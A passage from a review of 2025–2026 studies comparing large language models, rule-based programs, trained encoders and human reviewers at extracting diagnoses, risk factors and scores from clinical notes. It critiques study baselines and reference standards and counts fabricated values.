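That result rests on seven positive sentences, so each test part contained only two or three. If a system misses one of two positive sentences and makes no other mistake, its F1 for "present" falls from 1.00 to 0.67. The selection of sentences may also have favoured the rules, because all seven came from the part of the sample that the researchers had filtered with keyword rules, and none from the 1,200 sentences drawn at random. Wording that the rules didn't recognize was therefore less likely to reach the test. Dong and colleagues reduced this bias by pooling sentences chosen by the rules for all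 six conditions, but they couldn't remove it.

The direction of the result still makes sense, because a doctor can write a rule for a family history of cancer without seeing any examples. An LLM prompt doesn't need many examples either, so LLMs seem well suited to extracting rare conditions.

The specialists labelled sentences quickly, averaging 1.2 to 2.9 seconds each, because most had nothing to do with the condition. The whole process, including training, took from 8 hours for diabetes to 30 hours for smoking. Mixtral needed no labelling, but it took 12 to 24 seconds to process a sentence, compared with about a tenth of a second for CamemBERT. At those speeds, one pass through all 12,119 sentences would take 40 to 81 hours with Mixtral and about 20 minutes with CamemBERT. Much of this gap came from the hospital's software, since Dong and colleagues report that a different program cut Mixtral's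 time to 0.2 seconds per sentence.

A typing error probably caused one of CamemBERT's mistakes. A note listed "DT2non traité", meaning untreated type 2 diabetes, with no space before "non". The model attached the negation to the diabetes instead of the treatment and recorded that the patient did not have the disease.

### Varied wording

*Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* (Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM with a set of rules for identifying patients who might receive lecanemab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease. Both were developed using the same reports, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons in this group. Eligibility depends on a cognitive test score, evidence of amyloid protein in the brain, brain scan findings, other illnesses and current medicines. Doctors at the memory clinic of Bonn's university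 hospital had recorded these details in German consultation reports.

The LLM was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, running on the hospital's own computers. The comparison program used search patterns, small dictionaries of drugs and diseases, and rules for negation and family history. Both systems extracted the same fields, and identical software then classified each patient as eligible, not eligible or potentially eligible. Patients were potentially eligible if their report contained no reason for exclusion but lacked some necessary information.

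The researchers refined both systems on 97 reports, then tested them without further changes on 99 reports from other patients. Two clinicians had classified those patients independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The LLM classified 93 patients correctly (93.9%) and the rule-based system 79 (79.8%). The difference of 14.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.1 to 22.2, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

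The rules were 89.7% accurate on the reports that the researchers used to write them but 79.8% accurate on the new ones, while the LLM's accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 93.9%. Some of the rules' errors came from unfamiliar ways of saying that a scan showed no bleeding or stroke. The rules also treated possible diagnoses as confirmed and confused patients' amyloid results with the laboratory's reference ranges, which appear beside them in a report. They identified only 10 of the 16 eligible patients and wrongly classified four others as eligible. The LLM identified all 16 without any false positives.

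The LLM's six errors were mostly in applying the criteria, such as deciding whether psoriasis counted as an excluding immune disease. The study measured the accuracy of the final classification, so a system could miss one of a patient's two reasons for exclusion and still be correct. The results are good evidence that the LLM was better at this screening task, but they don't show how many individual facts either system got wrong.

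Varied wording also made hand-written rules less accurate in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues, 2026). The notes came from five Japanese outpatient clinics, not hospitals, and concerned patients with fever or suspected infections. Physicians wrote search patterns for each item after studying 622 labelled notes. On 151 notes from other patients, the patterns had an F1 of 0.685, averaged over nine groups of items. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.875 with 18 worked examples in its prompt.

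Claude's advantage was especially large for vaccination history and the date when symptoms began. To extract that date, a system has to combine a phrase such as "yesterday morning" with the date of the visit. A rule can do this for the phrases its author thought of, but patients and doctors use many others.

Yoshihara and colleagues also fine-tuned two of Google's open Gemma 2 models on the training notes. The larger, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.906. Its lead over Claude was 0.030, with a confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.140, so the test doesn't show which was better. The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.822, well above the rules. Physicians had labelled about 70% of the test notes individually and the rest in groups of three, and performance was similar on both sets of notes.

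### Keyword tasks and prompts built from errors

Rules did much better on a task that researchers defined largely by keywords. *Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes* (Wu, Kreider and colleagues, 2026) covers fluoropyrimidines, chemotherapy drugs that can damage the heart and cause hand-foot syndrome, a painful redness of the palms and soles. Experts labelled sentences in 236 notes from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, including discharge summaries and outpatient notes. When they labelled the same notes independently, their average agreement (kappa) was 0.77.

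The LLM was LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its zero-shot prompt listed relevant terms for each category and asked whether a sentence mentioned any of them. For "error-analysis prompting", the researchers ran this prompt on the training notes, collected the mistakes and added worked examples explaining the right answers. They then tested the revised prompt on the remaining notes, which they had not used to revise it. They repeated the whole procedure for five different divisions of the data.

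It is less clear whether they took the same care with the rules. They wrote the rules from 80% of the labelled notes, but the paper doesn't explain whether they wrote a new set for each of the five divisions. If they used one set throughout, they would have tested it on many of the notes they wrote it from, and its scores would be too high.

| Category | Rules | ClinicalBERT | LLaMA, zero-shot | LLaMA, error analysis |
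|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy drug | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Irregular heart rhythm | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.987 |
| Heart failure | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.727 | 0.889 |
| Heart valve problems | 0.928 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 1.000 |
| Treatment of hand-foot syndrome | 0.782 | 0.960 | 0.891 | 0.986 |
| Average of the four toxicity categories | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.854 | 0.965 |

These F1 scores may not all be calculated the same way. Wu and colleagues report using weighted averages, which normally combine the scores for positive and negative sentences. On heart failure, the error-analysis prompt had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.800. A weighted precision of 1.000 would require perfect precision on both groups, which would mean no errors and therefore perfect recall. The rules have a similar pair of figures for valve problems. The scores for both methods therefore seem to cover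 only positive sentences, whereas those for ClinicalBERT and the zero-shot prompt look like weighted averages.

The safest comparisons are between the rules (0.904 on average) and the error-analysis prompt (0.965), and between ClinicalBERT (0.884) and the zero-shot prompt (0.854). The paper lists only 8 to 25 cases per category, so even these differences are uncertain. Much simpler classifiers based on word counts did about as well as the encoders, and the best of them, logistic regression, averaged 0.914.

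Heart failure is the category where the rules beat both prompts, partly because of how the category was defined. It included leg swelling and fluid overload as well as heart failure itself, and the labels depended mainly on whether such terms appeared in the sentence, which suits a program that searches for listed terms. The zero-shot prompt listed "bilateral leg edema" (swelling of both legs), but the model rejected a sentence about "bilateral lower extremity edema", which means the same thing. A worked example in the revised prompt corrected this error.

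A system can score high on this category without being good at finding patients with heart failure. Leg swelling has other causes, including vein disease and some blood pressure drugs. Recording heart failure based on swollen legs would be an unsupported inference under i2b2's textual standard.

### Fixed templates and the rules-first hybrid

Wording is most regular when doctors fill in a template. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) used 2,923 CT reports on suspected pulmonary embolism from a radiology service covering 14 German hospitals. The template had 14 fields, including whether the patient had an embolism, where the clot was and whether the right side of the heart was under strain. Radiologists could edit the text the template produced.

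The rule-based program accepted a field only if its text exactly matched a permitted value and didn't contradict the other fields. If a radiologist changed "no pulmonary embolism" to "no central embolism", the program would flag the field as invalid because the new text wasn't a permitted value. Of 40,922 fields, it flagged 769 as invalid and 146 as missing. Two radiologists then read the reports with invalid fields and supplied the correct value for 647 of those fields. The other 122 remained invalid because the text was ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to fit to the permitted values.

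The researchers tested 22 LLMs with a zero-shot prompt that defined every field. The rule-based method had an F1 of 0.81, while Falcon3-10B, a fairly small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini both scored 0.98. Of the 22 LLMs, 20 scored higher than the rule-based method, one tied with it, and a very small one scored 0.65.

The rules were right on 98.5% of fields, which made them more accurate than seven of the LLMs. One of those seven, GPT-4.1 nano, was 97.8% accurate but had a higher F1 than the rules, at 0.92. A hospital choosing between the two would get a different answer depending on which score it used.

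Fink and colleagues also tested a hybrid that kept every value the rules accepted and sent only the invalid fields to an LLM. With the typical model, it reached an F1 of 0.99 and an accuracy of 99.8%. It made 85.6% fewer calls to the LLM, since most reports had no invalid fields, and the median time to process all the reports fell from 6.7 hours to 1.0 hour.

The reference standard favours the hybrid because any value that the rules accepted became the correct answer. The rules and the hybrid could therefore lose points only on the 2% of fields that the rules had flagged. An LLM working alone could lose points on any field, even one where it was right and the rules were wrong.

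The researchers checked 400 accepted values against labels that radiologists had made independently and found no errors by the rules. With that sample size, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%. The hybrid was only about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the best standalone LLMs (99.8% against 99.5%), so undetected errors in the reference could account for the difference. The check also covered only reports in which the rules had accepted every field, leaving out the edited reports where errors seem most likely. The savings in time and computing are much better established than the gain in accuracy.

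The hybrid failed most often because the LLM chose a value for a field that the radiologists had left as invalid. The study didn't test how the LLMs would handle missing fields, because the hybrid never sent those fields to a model and the scoring excluded them.

This design would be harder to use on ordinary discharge summaries because it depends on detecting when the rules fail. A value outside a template's permitted list is an obvious sign of failure, but rules can fail on free text without any such sign. For example, when NegEx misses the negation in "unremarkable for pneumonia", it doesn't flag the entry for an LLM to check. A hybrid might work if rules handled the more regular parts of a summary, such as a medication list in a standard format, and an LLM handled the narrative.

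### Fair baselines

When a study compares an LLM with an older tool, the winner's lead means little if the loser was a poor older tool or an outdated or badly prompted LLM. The table shows how both were set up in the studies that report scores for each. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Study and test records | Older tool | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Miklitz and colleagues: 99 memory clinic reports | Rules refined on 97 reports; accuracy 0.798 | gpt-oss-120b, prompts refined on the same 97 reports; accuracy 0.939 |
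| Yoshihara and colleagues: 151 outpatient notes | Rules written from 622 notes; F1 0.685 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 examples; F1 0.875 |
| Wu and colleagues: 236 oncology notes, five divisions | Rules written from 80% of the notes; F1 0.904 | LLaMA 3.1 8B, examples based on training errors; F1 0.965 |
| Fink and colleagues: 2,923 template reports | Exact-match rules; F1 0.81 | Falcon3-10B, instructions only; F1 0.98 |
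| Aberle and colleagues: about 330 sentences on smoking | Encoder trained on about 2,900 sentences; F1 0.97 | OpenAI open model, 20 billion parameters; F1 0.88–0.90 |

In the four rows where the LLM did better, the older tool was a set of rules that the researchers had written themselves. Miklitz and colleagues matched the tuning material for the two tools, but their rule-based program used small dictionaries, and a hospital that had maintained its rules for years might get closer to the LLM. The LLM's lead in the Japanese study is more convincing because the rule writers could draw on 622 notes, while Claude received 18 examples.

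Beating rules also doesn't show that an LLM would beat a trained encoder. Neither the Bonn study nor the Japanese one included an encoder, although the 622 Japanese notes might have been enough to train one for the common symptoms. The Rennes, Pittsburgh and *SmokeBERT* studies each tested rules, an encoder and an LLM, but they used small or ageing LLMs. The newest LLM family in the table, gpt-oss, dates from August 2025, so these results probably understate what a hospital could achieve with a current model.

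The label "LLM" can also be misleading. Spiero and colleagues use it for both of their Dutch models, although both are encoders, and report an F1 of only 0.08 for "prompt-based" extraction. That figure doesn't show how well prompting works on Dutch notes with a model originally built to follow written instructions, because the researchers didn't test one. To make the encoders respond to prompts, they attached a text-generating component and trained the result on machine-translated conversations between patients and doctors. For most symptoms, the converted models gave the same answer for every note. When trained as ordinary classifiers, the encoders scored 0.69 and 0.74.

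## Hospital studies that compared language models with human reviewers

Hospitals without extraction software need people to read the notes, so several studies have compared LLMs only with human reviewers. In most of these studies, reviewers supplied the reference standard. In three, the researchers also scored individual doctors or other clinicians on the same task. LLMs usually agreed closely with reviewers on facts that a note states plainly, such as a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but less often on those that require judgement, such as whether a patient's symptoms were getting worse.

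### Diagnoses, drugs and allergies

*An automated information extraction model for unstructured discharge letters* tested OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, on 20 German discharge letters, ten from each of two institutions. The researchers then revised the prompt and repeated the test.

| Item | Accuracy, first prompt | Accuracy, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Primary diagnosis | 85% | 95% |
| Secondary diagnoses | 55.8% | 88.9% |
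| Medications | 85.9% | 92.2% |
| Allergies | 100% | Not reported |

If each letter has one primary diagnosis, the improvement from 85% to 95% is a rise from 17 correct letters to 19. With a sample of 20, a score of 85% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 97%. Accuracy on secondary diagnoses improved much more, but the researchers seem to have used the same 20 letters to find faults in the prompt and to test the new version, so the revised prompt would probably do less well on new letters.

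A study in the *International Journal of Obesity* (July 2026) used more documents and a simpler task. According to HCC Buddy's article for medical coders, *A new study graded an AI comorbidity reader against billing codes* (2026), an LLM marked four conditions as present or absent in 350 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries from 341 adults with obesity. The article doesn't name the model, so the model's age is unclear.

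The study's main reference standard was the hospital's billing codes, which may not match what the summary says. Against these codes, the model's F1 ranged from 0.815 to 0.948. The researchers also compared the model with a manual review of all 350 summaries, which is the more useful test of extraction:

| Condition | Summaries with a billing code for it | Accuracy against manual review | Approximate disagreements |
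|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 60.0% | 0.971 | 10 |
| Obstructive sleep apnea | 29.4% | 0.966 | 12 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 45.4% | 0.963 | 13 |
| Hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) | 55.4% | 0.863 | 48 |

Hyperlipidemia accounts for more disagreements than the other three conditions combined. This may be because summaries often list a cholesterol-lowering drug without the diagnosis, so the reader must decide whether to infer it. The i2b2 specialists also agreed least about a closely related condition, hypertriglyceridemia, when they judged stated facts.

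### GPT-4 and five doctors on the same reports

*The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* (Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models from November 2023, versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with five radiation oncology doctors in Seville, two of them residents. The documents were 250 Spanish reports on cancer patients' medical histories, not discharge summaries. Each doctor read 50 reports, and the models processed all 250. Doctors and models filled in the same form, which covered 14 conditions and risk factors such as diabetes, heart disease and smoking.

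| | Missed, out of 569 | Wrongly recorded | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64 | 12 | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 18 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 19 | 88.2% | 96.4% |

GPT-4 found 46 more true items than the doctors and made six more false entries. Kidney disease accounted for half of the 46, because the doctors missed 24 of the 39 cases and GPT-4 missed one. Some doctors had decided that kidney stones were not a relevant kidney disease, but the physician who set the reference standard counted them. Neither the doctors nor the models had received a definition.

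Excluding kidney disease raises the doctors' sensitivity to 92.5%, while GPT-4's stays at 96.8%. GPT-4 still did better, but much of its lead came from a disagreement about what counted as kidney disease. A one-line definition might have removed most of that part of the lead.

The doctors and GPT-4 also tended to make different mistakes. The doctors more often overlooked a condition that the report stated, which Wals Zurita and colleagues attribute to distraction or tiredness. GPT-4 more often inferred a condition from a drug or the context. The reference standard accepted an unstated condition only when the drug or context necessarily implied it. One report mentioned mild emphysema and decades of smoking but not COPD, and GPT-4 recorded COPD in five of ten runs, which counted as an error. GPT-4 also sometimes recorded a condition as present when its name appeared in the report with nothing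 after the colon.

To test consistency, the researchers ran both models on all the reports once a day for ten days. GPT-4 gave identical answers every time for 73.6% of reports (the paper's abstract gives 76%), compared with 59.2% for GPT-3.5. Each doctor read a report only once, so the study has no equivalent figure for doctors.

The form allowed only "yes" or "no" for most conditions, with no option for "not documented". The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether GPT-4 could distinguish conditions a doctor had ruled out from those the report never mentioned.

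### Longer notes and more conditions

In the US study *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested 46 LLMs on 200 MIMIC-IV discharge notes and 180 admission notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), asking about 29 conditions one at a time. A version of GPT-4 had a recall of 60.9%, much lower than the 96.8% in Seville, and a precision of 83.1%.

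The discharge notes had a median length of 1,553 words, and the 29 conditions included some that a reader may have to infer from test results, such as disorders of fluids and electrolytes (salts in the blood). Performance varied widely between conditions. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had average F1 scores of about 93% on hypertension and about 77% on drug abuse. Only nine patients had the drug abuse label, so the true figure for that condition could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 90%.

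Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, released in December 2024, had the highest overall F1, at 72.5%. Twelve models from four developers scored between 70.3% and 72.5%. Such similar scores suggest that something the models had in common, such as the prompt or the reference labels, was limiting their performance.

The labels are a plausible cause. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the discharge notes, supervised by a senior radiologist who spot-checked their work. No note was labelled independently by two people, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement. The resident recorded peptic ulcer disease in 23.5% of the discharged patients, while the student recorded it in 4.4% of the NIH patients. The two hospitals treat different people, but 23.5% seems high, and the resident may have used a broader definition than the student.

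Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, tried to reproduce a manual review of comorbidities in 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital. The table shows how much scores for one model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 released in April 2024, varied between the two studies.

| Study | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
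| Martin and colleagues, Calgary | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, United States | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The Calgary figures are averages across conditions, while the US figures pool all the answers, which may explain part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in the notes, the prompts, the choice of conditions and the reviewers' standards.

A model can also achieve high recall by giving too many positive answers. In Calgary, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters found 97% of the comorbidities, but about six in ten of the conditions it reported were wrong. The most extreme case in the US study was a very small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which had a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.1%, the same scores a program would get if it answered "yes" to every question.

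### Errors in routine registry data

Researchers can avoid new labelling by using data that hospital staff have already entered by hand, but those entries contain mistakes too. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, used records of 100 prostate cancer patients in Tübingen, Germany. Study nurses and physicians had entered data from the patients' notes into an international radiotherapy registry. The researchers developed prompts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (July 2024) on 90 patients and tested them on the other ten, with 61 fields per patient.

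A medical physicist checked the registry entries for the ten test patients and found that about 7.5% needed correction. Most corrections were to the date of diagnosis and the date of the first ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily activities. Staff had entered a wrong value or left out one that was in the notes.

The first ECOG date had also caused mismatches among the 90 development patients. For 24 of them, the model had returned a date but the registry field was empty. The researchers checked the notes and found that 23 of the 24 did contain an ECOG score that staff had not entered. They credit the model with finding all 23, but in their own table its date was correct for only 14. In one case it had returned 1 January 1901, the placeholder for an unknown date.

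Overall, the model matched 83.6% of the fields for the development patients, whose registry data the researchers had only spot-checked, and 83.8% for the test patients, for whom they used the corrected values. Registry errors therefore probably explain only a small part of the disagreement, though ten patients are too few to be sure. The match rates also include fields that did not test extraction, such as the study site, which was the same for every patient.

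Dates were hard for the model partly because doctors wrote them in different ways, sometimes giving only a month and year. It got the exact date of diagnosis right for five of the ten test patients. Using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 didn't help, as it matched only 80% of the test fields.

### Lung disease and worsening symptoms

A Stanford study compared easier and harder questions about the same clinic notes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) used notes from 100 patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Three specialists independently answered ten yes/no questions about each note, then met to agree on the correct answers. The researchers asked each of 12 LLMs the same questions ten times.

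The three specialists' individual answers were 96.2% accurate on average. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, scored 97.5%. Seven of the 12 models showed no statistically significant difference from the doctors. Grading the doctors against a consensus they had helped to reach probably made their scores too high.

Every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to 100% accurate on the easiest question, whether the patient had sarcoidosis. Doctors usually confirm this disease with a biopsy and record the result clearly. The hardest question was whether breathing symptoms had got worse, and accuracy was generally between 80% and 90%. Some notes described an increased cough in the history section but called the patient "clinically stable" in the assessment. Chen and colleagues attribute many of these contradictions to text copied from earlier notes. The contradictions also caused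 more disagreement among the specialists.

The high scores depended on detailed instructions. Simple questions had worked poorly on ten practice notes, so a specialist added rules and revised them until GPT-4o answered every practice question correctly. One rule was to record interstitial lung disease if the patient took nintedanib or pirfenidone, two drugs for lung scarring. Under that rule, inferring the disease from either drug always counted as correct. In the Seville study, inferring a condition from a drug counted as correct only if the drug necessarily implied that condition.

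Choosing among seven types of lung disease was harder than answering yes or no. gpt-oss-120b was 91.1% accurate on that question, though the researchers had not refined its prompt in the same way. Models sometimes returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead of one, so the score also depended on the rule for interpreting those lists.

### Charlson scores

Researchers use the Charlson Comorbidity Index to predict a patient's risk of death. It adds up points for the patient's illnesses, with more points for serious ones. To calculate it, a reader has to extract the diagnoses and decide which of 17 categories each belongs to. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (Borcard, Calek and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on the free-text diagnosis lists of 200 patients at a Zurich orthopaedic hospital. Two surgeons and a chiropractor scored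 the lists independently and then agreed on a reference score for each.

The models' totals exactly matched the reference for 34% to 79% of patients, depending on the model and prompt. Each pair of human raters gave the same total for 84% to 89% of patients. gpt-oss-120b did best, at 79%, when given scoring guidelines that the raters had written. GPT-5, also released in August 2025, scored 75% without the guidelines and 70% with them.

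These percentages look low beside the scores for individual facts, but an exact total is a stricter test. Suppose a model classifies each of the 17 categories correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent:

- Probability that all 17 are correct = 0.97^17 = 0.60

Only about 60% of patients would then have every answer correct, although a few more might have the right total because two errors cancelled out.

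Accuracy was much lower for sicker patients. The study included 50 patients from each of four ASA classes, which anaesthetists use to rate patients from healthy (I) to life-threateningly ill (IV).

| ASA class | gpt-oss-120b with guidelines | GPT-5 without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| II | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| III | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| IV | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The near-perfect result in class I is weak evidence of accuracy, because most of those patients probably scored zero. They were healthy apart from their orthopaedic problem, and 43 of the 50 were under 50 years old. The prompt also supplied the points for age.

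The human raters also found class IV harder. R² measures agreement, penalizing large errors more than near misses, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Pairs of raters scored 1.00 in class I but only 0.73 to 0.87 in class IV. In class IV, gpt-oss-120b often missed the exact total, but its R² against the consensus was 0.76, within the range for pairs of raters.

Borcard and colleagues then reviewed every case in which a leading model disagreed with the consensus, including 43 for gpt-oss-120b with guidelines. Of those 43, they judged the model right in 11, the consensus right in 22, and the other ten lists too vague for a definite score. For example, a list might mention kidney failure without giving its stage, which determines whether it earns points. Crediting the model with the 11 cases would raise its accuracy from 0.79 to 0.84. The reviewers had set the original consensus and knew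 which score was the model's, so they may have favoured their own answers.

The paper concludes that the quality of the records limits accuracy more than the models' reasoning does, but its error counts don't support this. Mistakes in applying the Charlson rules accounted for 42% to 58% of the disagreements, inadequate diagnosis lists for 22% to 32%, and errors in extracting the diagnoses for 12% to 29%. Software could apply the rules once a model had extracted the diagnoses, but it would still need details such as the stage of kidney disease.

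### Side effects of immunotherapy

Small models did worst at identifying side effects of treatment. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), researchers at Lausanne University Hospital tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on 400 French discharge letters about cancer patients. The models had to find 12 kinds of immune-related adverse event, in which a cancer treatment leads the immune system to attack healthy organs. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4 from December 2024, had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.35. Its category scores ranged from 0.09 for joint and muscle problems to 0.67 for pancreatitis.

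The models could find plainly stated facts in letters of this length. In another test, the researchers inserted two sentences at different points in a discharge letter, one naming a dinosaur and the other giving its colour, and asked for the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.998 on this test but 0.21 on adverse events.

The need to judge cause probably explains the difference. Colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, counts as an immune-related adverse event only if the treatment caused it, and readers may have to infer the cause from the letter. The study doesn't separate this difficulty from the effects of small models and short instructions, and it gives no score for doctors on the same letters.

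### What agreement with reviewers can establish

If a registry already relies on trained reviewers, high agreement between a model and those reviewers on a new sample of the registry's notes is good evidence that the model could do the same job for the same fields. It is weaker evidence that the model's answers are correct, because reviewers and models can make the same mistakes.

Studies that check only disagreements between the model and the human reviewer are especially likely to miss errors that both make. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 true diagnoses, and a doctor and a model each miss ten, including four that both miss. Checking only the disagreements will recover the 12 diagnoses that only one of them found, but not the four that both missed. The reference standard will then contain 96 diagnoses, and the doctor and the model will each appear to have found 94% (90/96) instead of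 90%. Wals Zurita and colleagues reduced this risk by having the physician who settled disagreements reread all the reports.

A model can also score higher than doctors without being better at reading notes, if it interprets a category the same way as whoever set the reference standard. The kidney disease category in the Seville study is an example. Agreement with a reference standard drawn from notes can't show whether the patient actually has the diagnosis.

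### Results by type of fact and age of model

The table runs roughly from stated facts to judgements. The scores use different measures, so small differences between rows mean nothing.

| Type of fact | Documents | Model and release date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 20 German discharge letters | GPT-4, 2023 | Accuracy 100% |
| Four common conditions | 350 US discharge summaries | Not named | Accuracy 86–97% |
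| 14 conditions and risk factors | 250 Spanish history reports | GPT-4, November 2023 | Sensitivity and precision 96.8% |
| 29 conditions, some inferred | 380 US notes | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | F1 72.5% |
| 61 registry fields, many of them dates | 36 German notes from ten patients | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | Match rate 83.8% |
| Ten questions on lung disease | 100 US clinic notes | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Accuracy 97.5% |
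| Exact Charlson score | 200 Swiss diagnosis lists | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Accuracy 79% |
| Side effects of immunotherapy | 400 Swiss discharge letters | Phi-4, December 2024 | Macro F1 0.35 |

The newest models named in these studies' results, GPT-5 and gpt-oss, were more than a year old by late 2026. Current models may well do better, particularly at applying complicated rules such as those for Charlson scores. But they would not remove contradictions from the notes or settle whether kidney stones count as kidney disease.

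A newer model can also do worse with an existing prompt. In the Stanford study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an accuracy of 92.0% and a recall of 0.80, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 95.5% and a recall of 0.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have performed less well under the strict instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". They had refined the prompts on GPT-4o and used them unchanged for every other model. A hospital that replaces its model should therefore repeat the comparison with its own reviewers before relying on the old accuracy figures.

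## Counts of fabricated, inferred and omitted findings

Besides reporting accuracy and F1, some researchers have classified each error by type. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. These rates are for summarization rather than extraction. A model writing a summary chooses what to include and how to phrase it, whereas a model extracting values has to decide for each field whether the note contains an answer.

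### Values for fields the note leaves blank

In extraction, the clearest kind of fabricated finding is a value in a field for which the note gives none, which is how *ExtractBench* defines a hallucination. The most useful measure of fabrication is therefore:

- False-value rate = blank fields that the model filled / all fields that the note leaves blank

Researchers often divide by all notes or all fields instead, which gives a lower figure.

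*Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering* (Yamagishi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) tested a Japanese version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 135 Japanese radiology reports, written by nine radiologists about the scans of 15 lung cancer patients. The model extracted the tumour's size, side and position. It got the size wrong in 36 reports. Of these, 23 stated no size, and the model made one up in 22 and returned a cancer stage category in one. The remaining 13 stated a size, but the model returned a wrong size in eight and nothing in five.

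The 22 invented sizes amount to 16.3% of all reports, but this understates the problem because the model could invent a size only where the report lacked one. The researchers don't say how many reports lacked a size, but their results for a rule-based program set limits on the number. That program made no errors on reports without a size, so all such reports must be among the 93 it got right. Between 23 and 93 reports therefore lacked a size, and the LLM's false-value rate on these reports was between 24% (22/93) and 96% (22/23).

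The rule-based program had similar overall accuracy on size (68.9%, against 73.3% for the LLM). It invented no sizes but returned nothing for 39 reports that stated one. In a study of tumour size, those blanks would shrink the sample, while the LLM's invented sizes would be treated as real measurements. On side and position, however, 22 of the LLM's 23 errors were empty values and one was a wrong position.

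Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, provide enough detail to calculate false-value rates. They asked GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 to extract results of two dementia assessments, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), from New York hospital notes. These are the results for the 710 notes with usable output:

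| Assessment | Notes without a result | GPT-4 returned one anyway | LLaMA-2 returned one anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE | 115 | 39 (34%) | 49 (43%) |
| CDR | 608 | 76 (13%) | 119 (20%) |

The paper reports a "true negative rate" of 98.7% for GPT-4 on the MMSE, but this is the share of GPT-4's blanks that were correct (76 of 77). Specificity, as usually defined, is the share of the 115 notes without an MMSE score for which GPT-4 returned a blank, which was 66% (76/115).

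In the notes that two reviewers had checked, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had completely made up three MMSE scores and reported 17 that belonged to another test, probably taken from elsewhere in the note. LLaMA-2 had made up 27 and reported 19 that belonged to another test. Scores from another test are just as wrong in a database as invented ones, and harder for a reviewer to catch. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review, cites only the invented scores, which makes GPT-4 look nine times as reliable as LLaMA-2.

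The reference answers for these notes may also contain errors. The reviewers made them by correcting GPT-4's output, which could favour GPT-4. When asked directly, the reviewers judged GPT-4's CDR answers correct in 98% of notes. That is hard to reconcile with the 76 notes (about 11%) where GPT-4 returned a CDR result and the reference had none. The reference may be wrong in some of those 76 notes, or the reviewers may have overlooked false values when answering the direct question.

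*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate. Google's MedGemma returned a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. But the 1,063 cases are all the possible combinations of a variable and a value, not just the blank fields, so the rate among blank fields must have been higher unless every field was blank. Where independent raters agreed with each other, the reference matched their answer only 81% of the time, so errors in the reference could easily have changed a count as small as 13.

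In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) tested seven LLMs on 864 synthetic passages in the style of breast cancer pathology reports. Because they generated the passages, they knew that 419 contained no correct value for the field in question. The models had specificities of 96.0% to 99.5%, which corresponds to between two and 17 false values per model. The count for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 21 false positives for it, not two.

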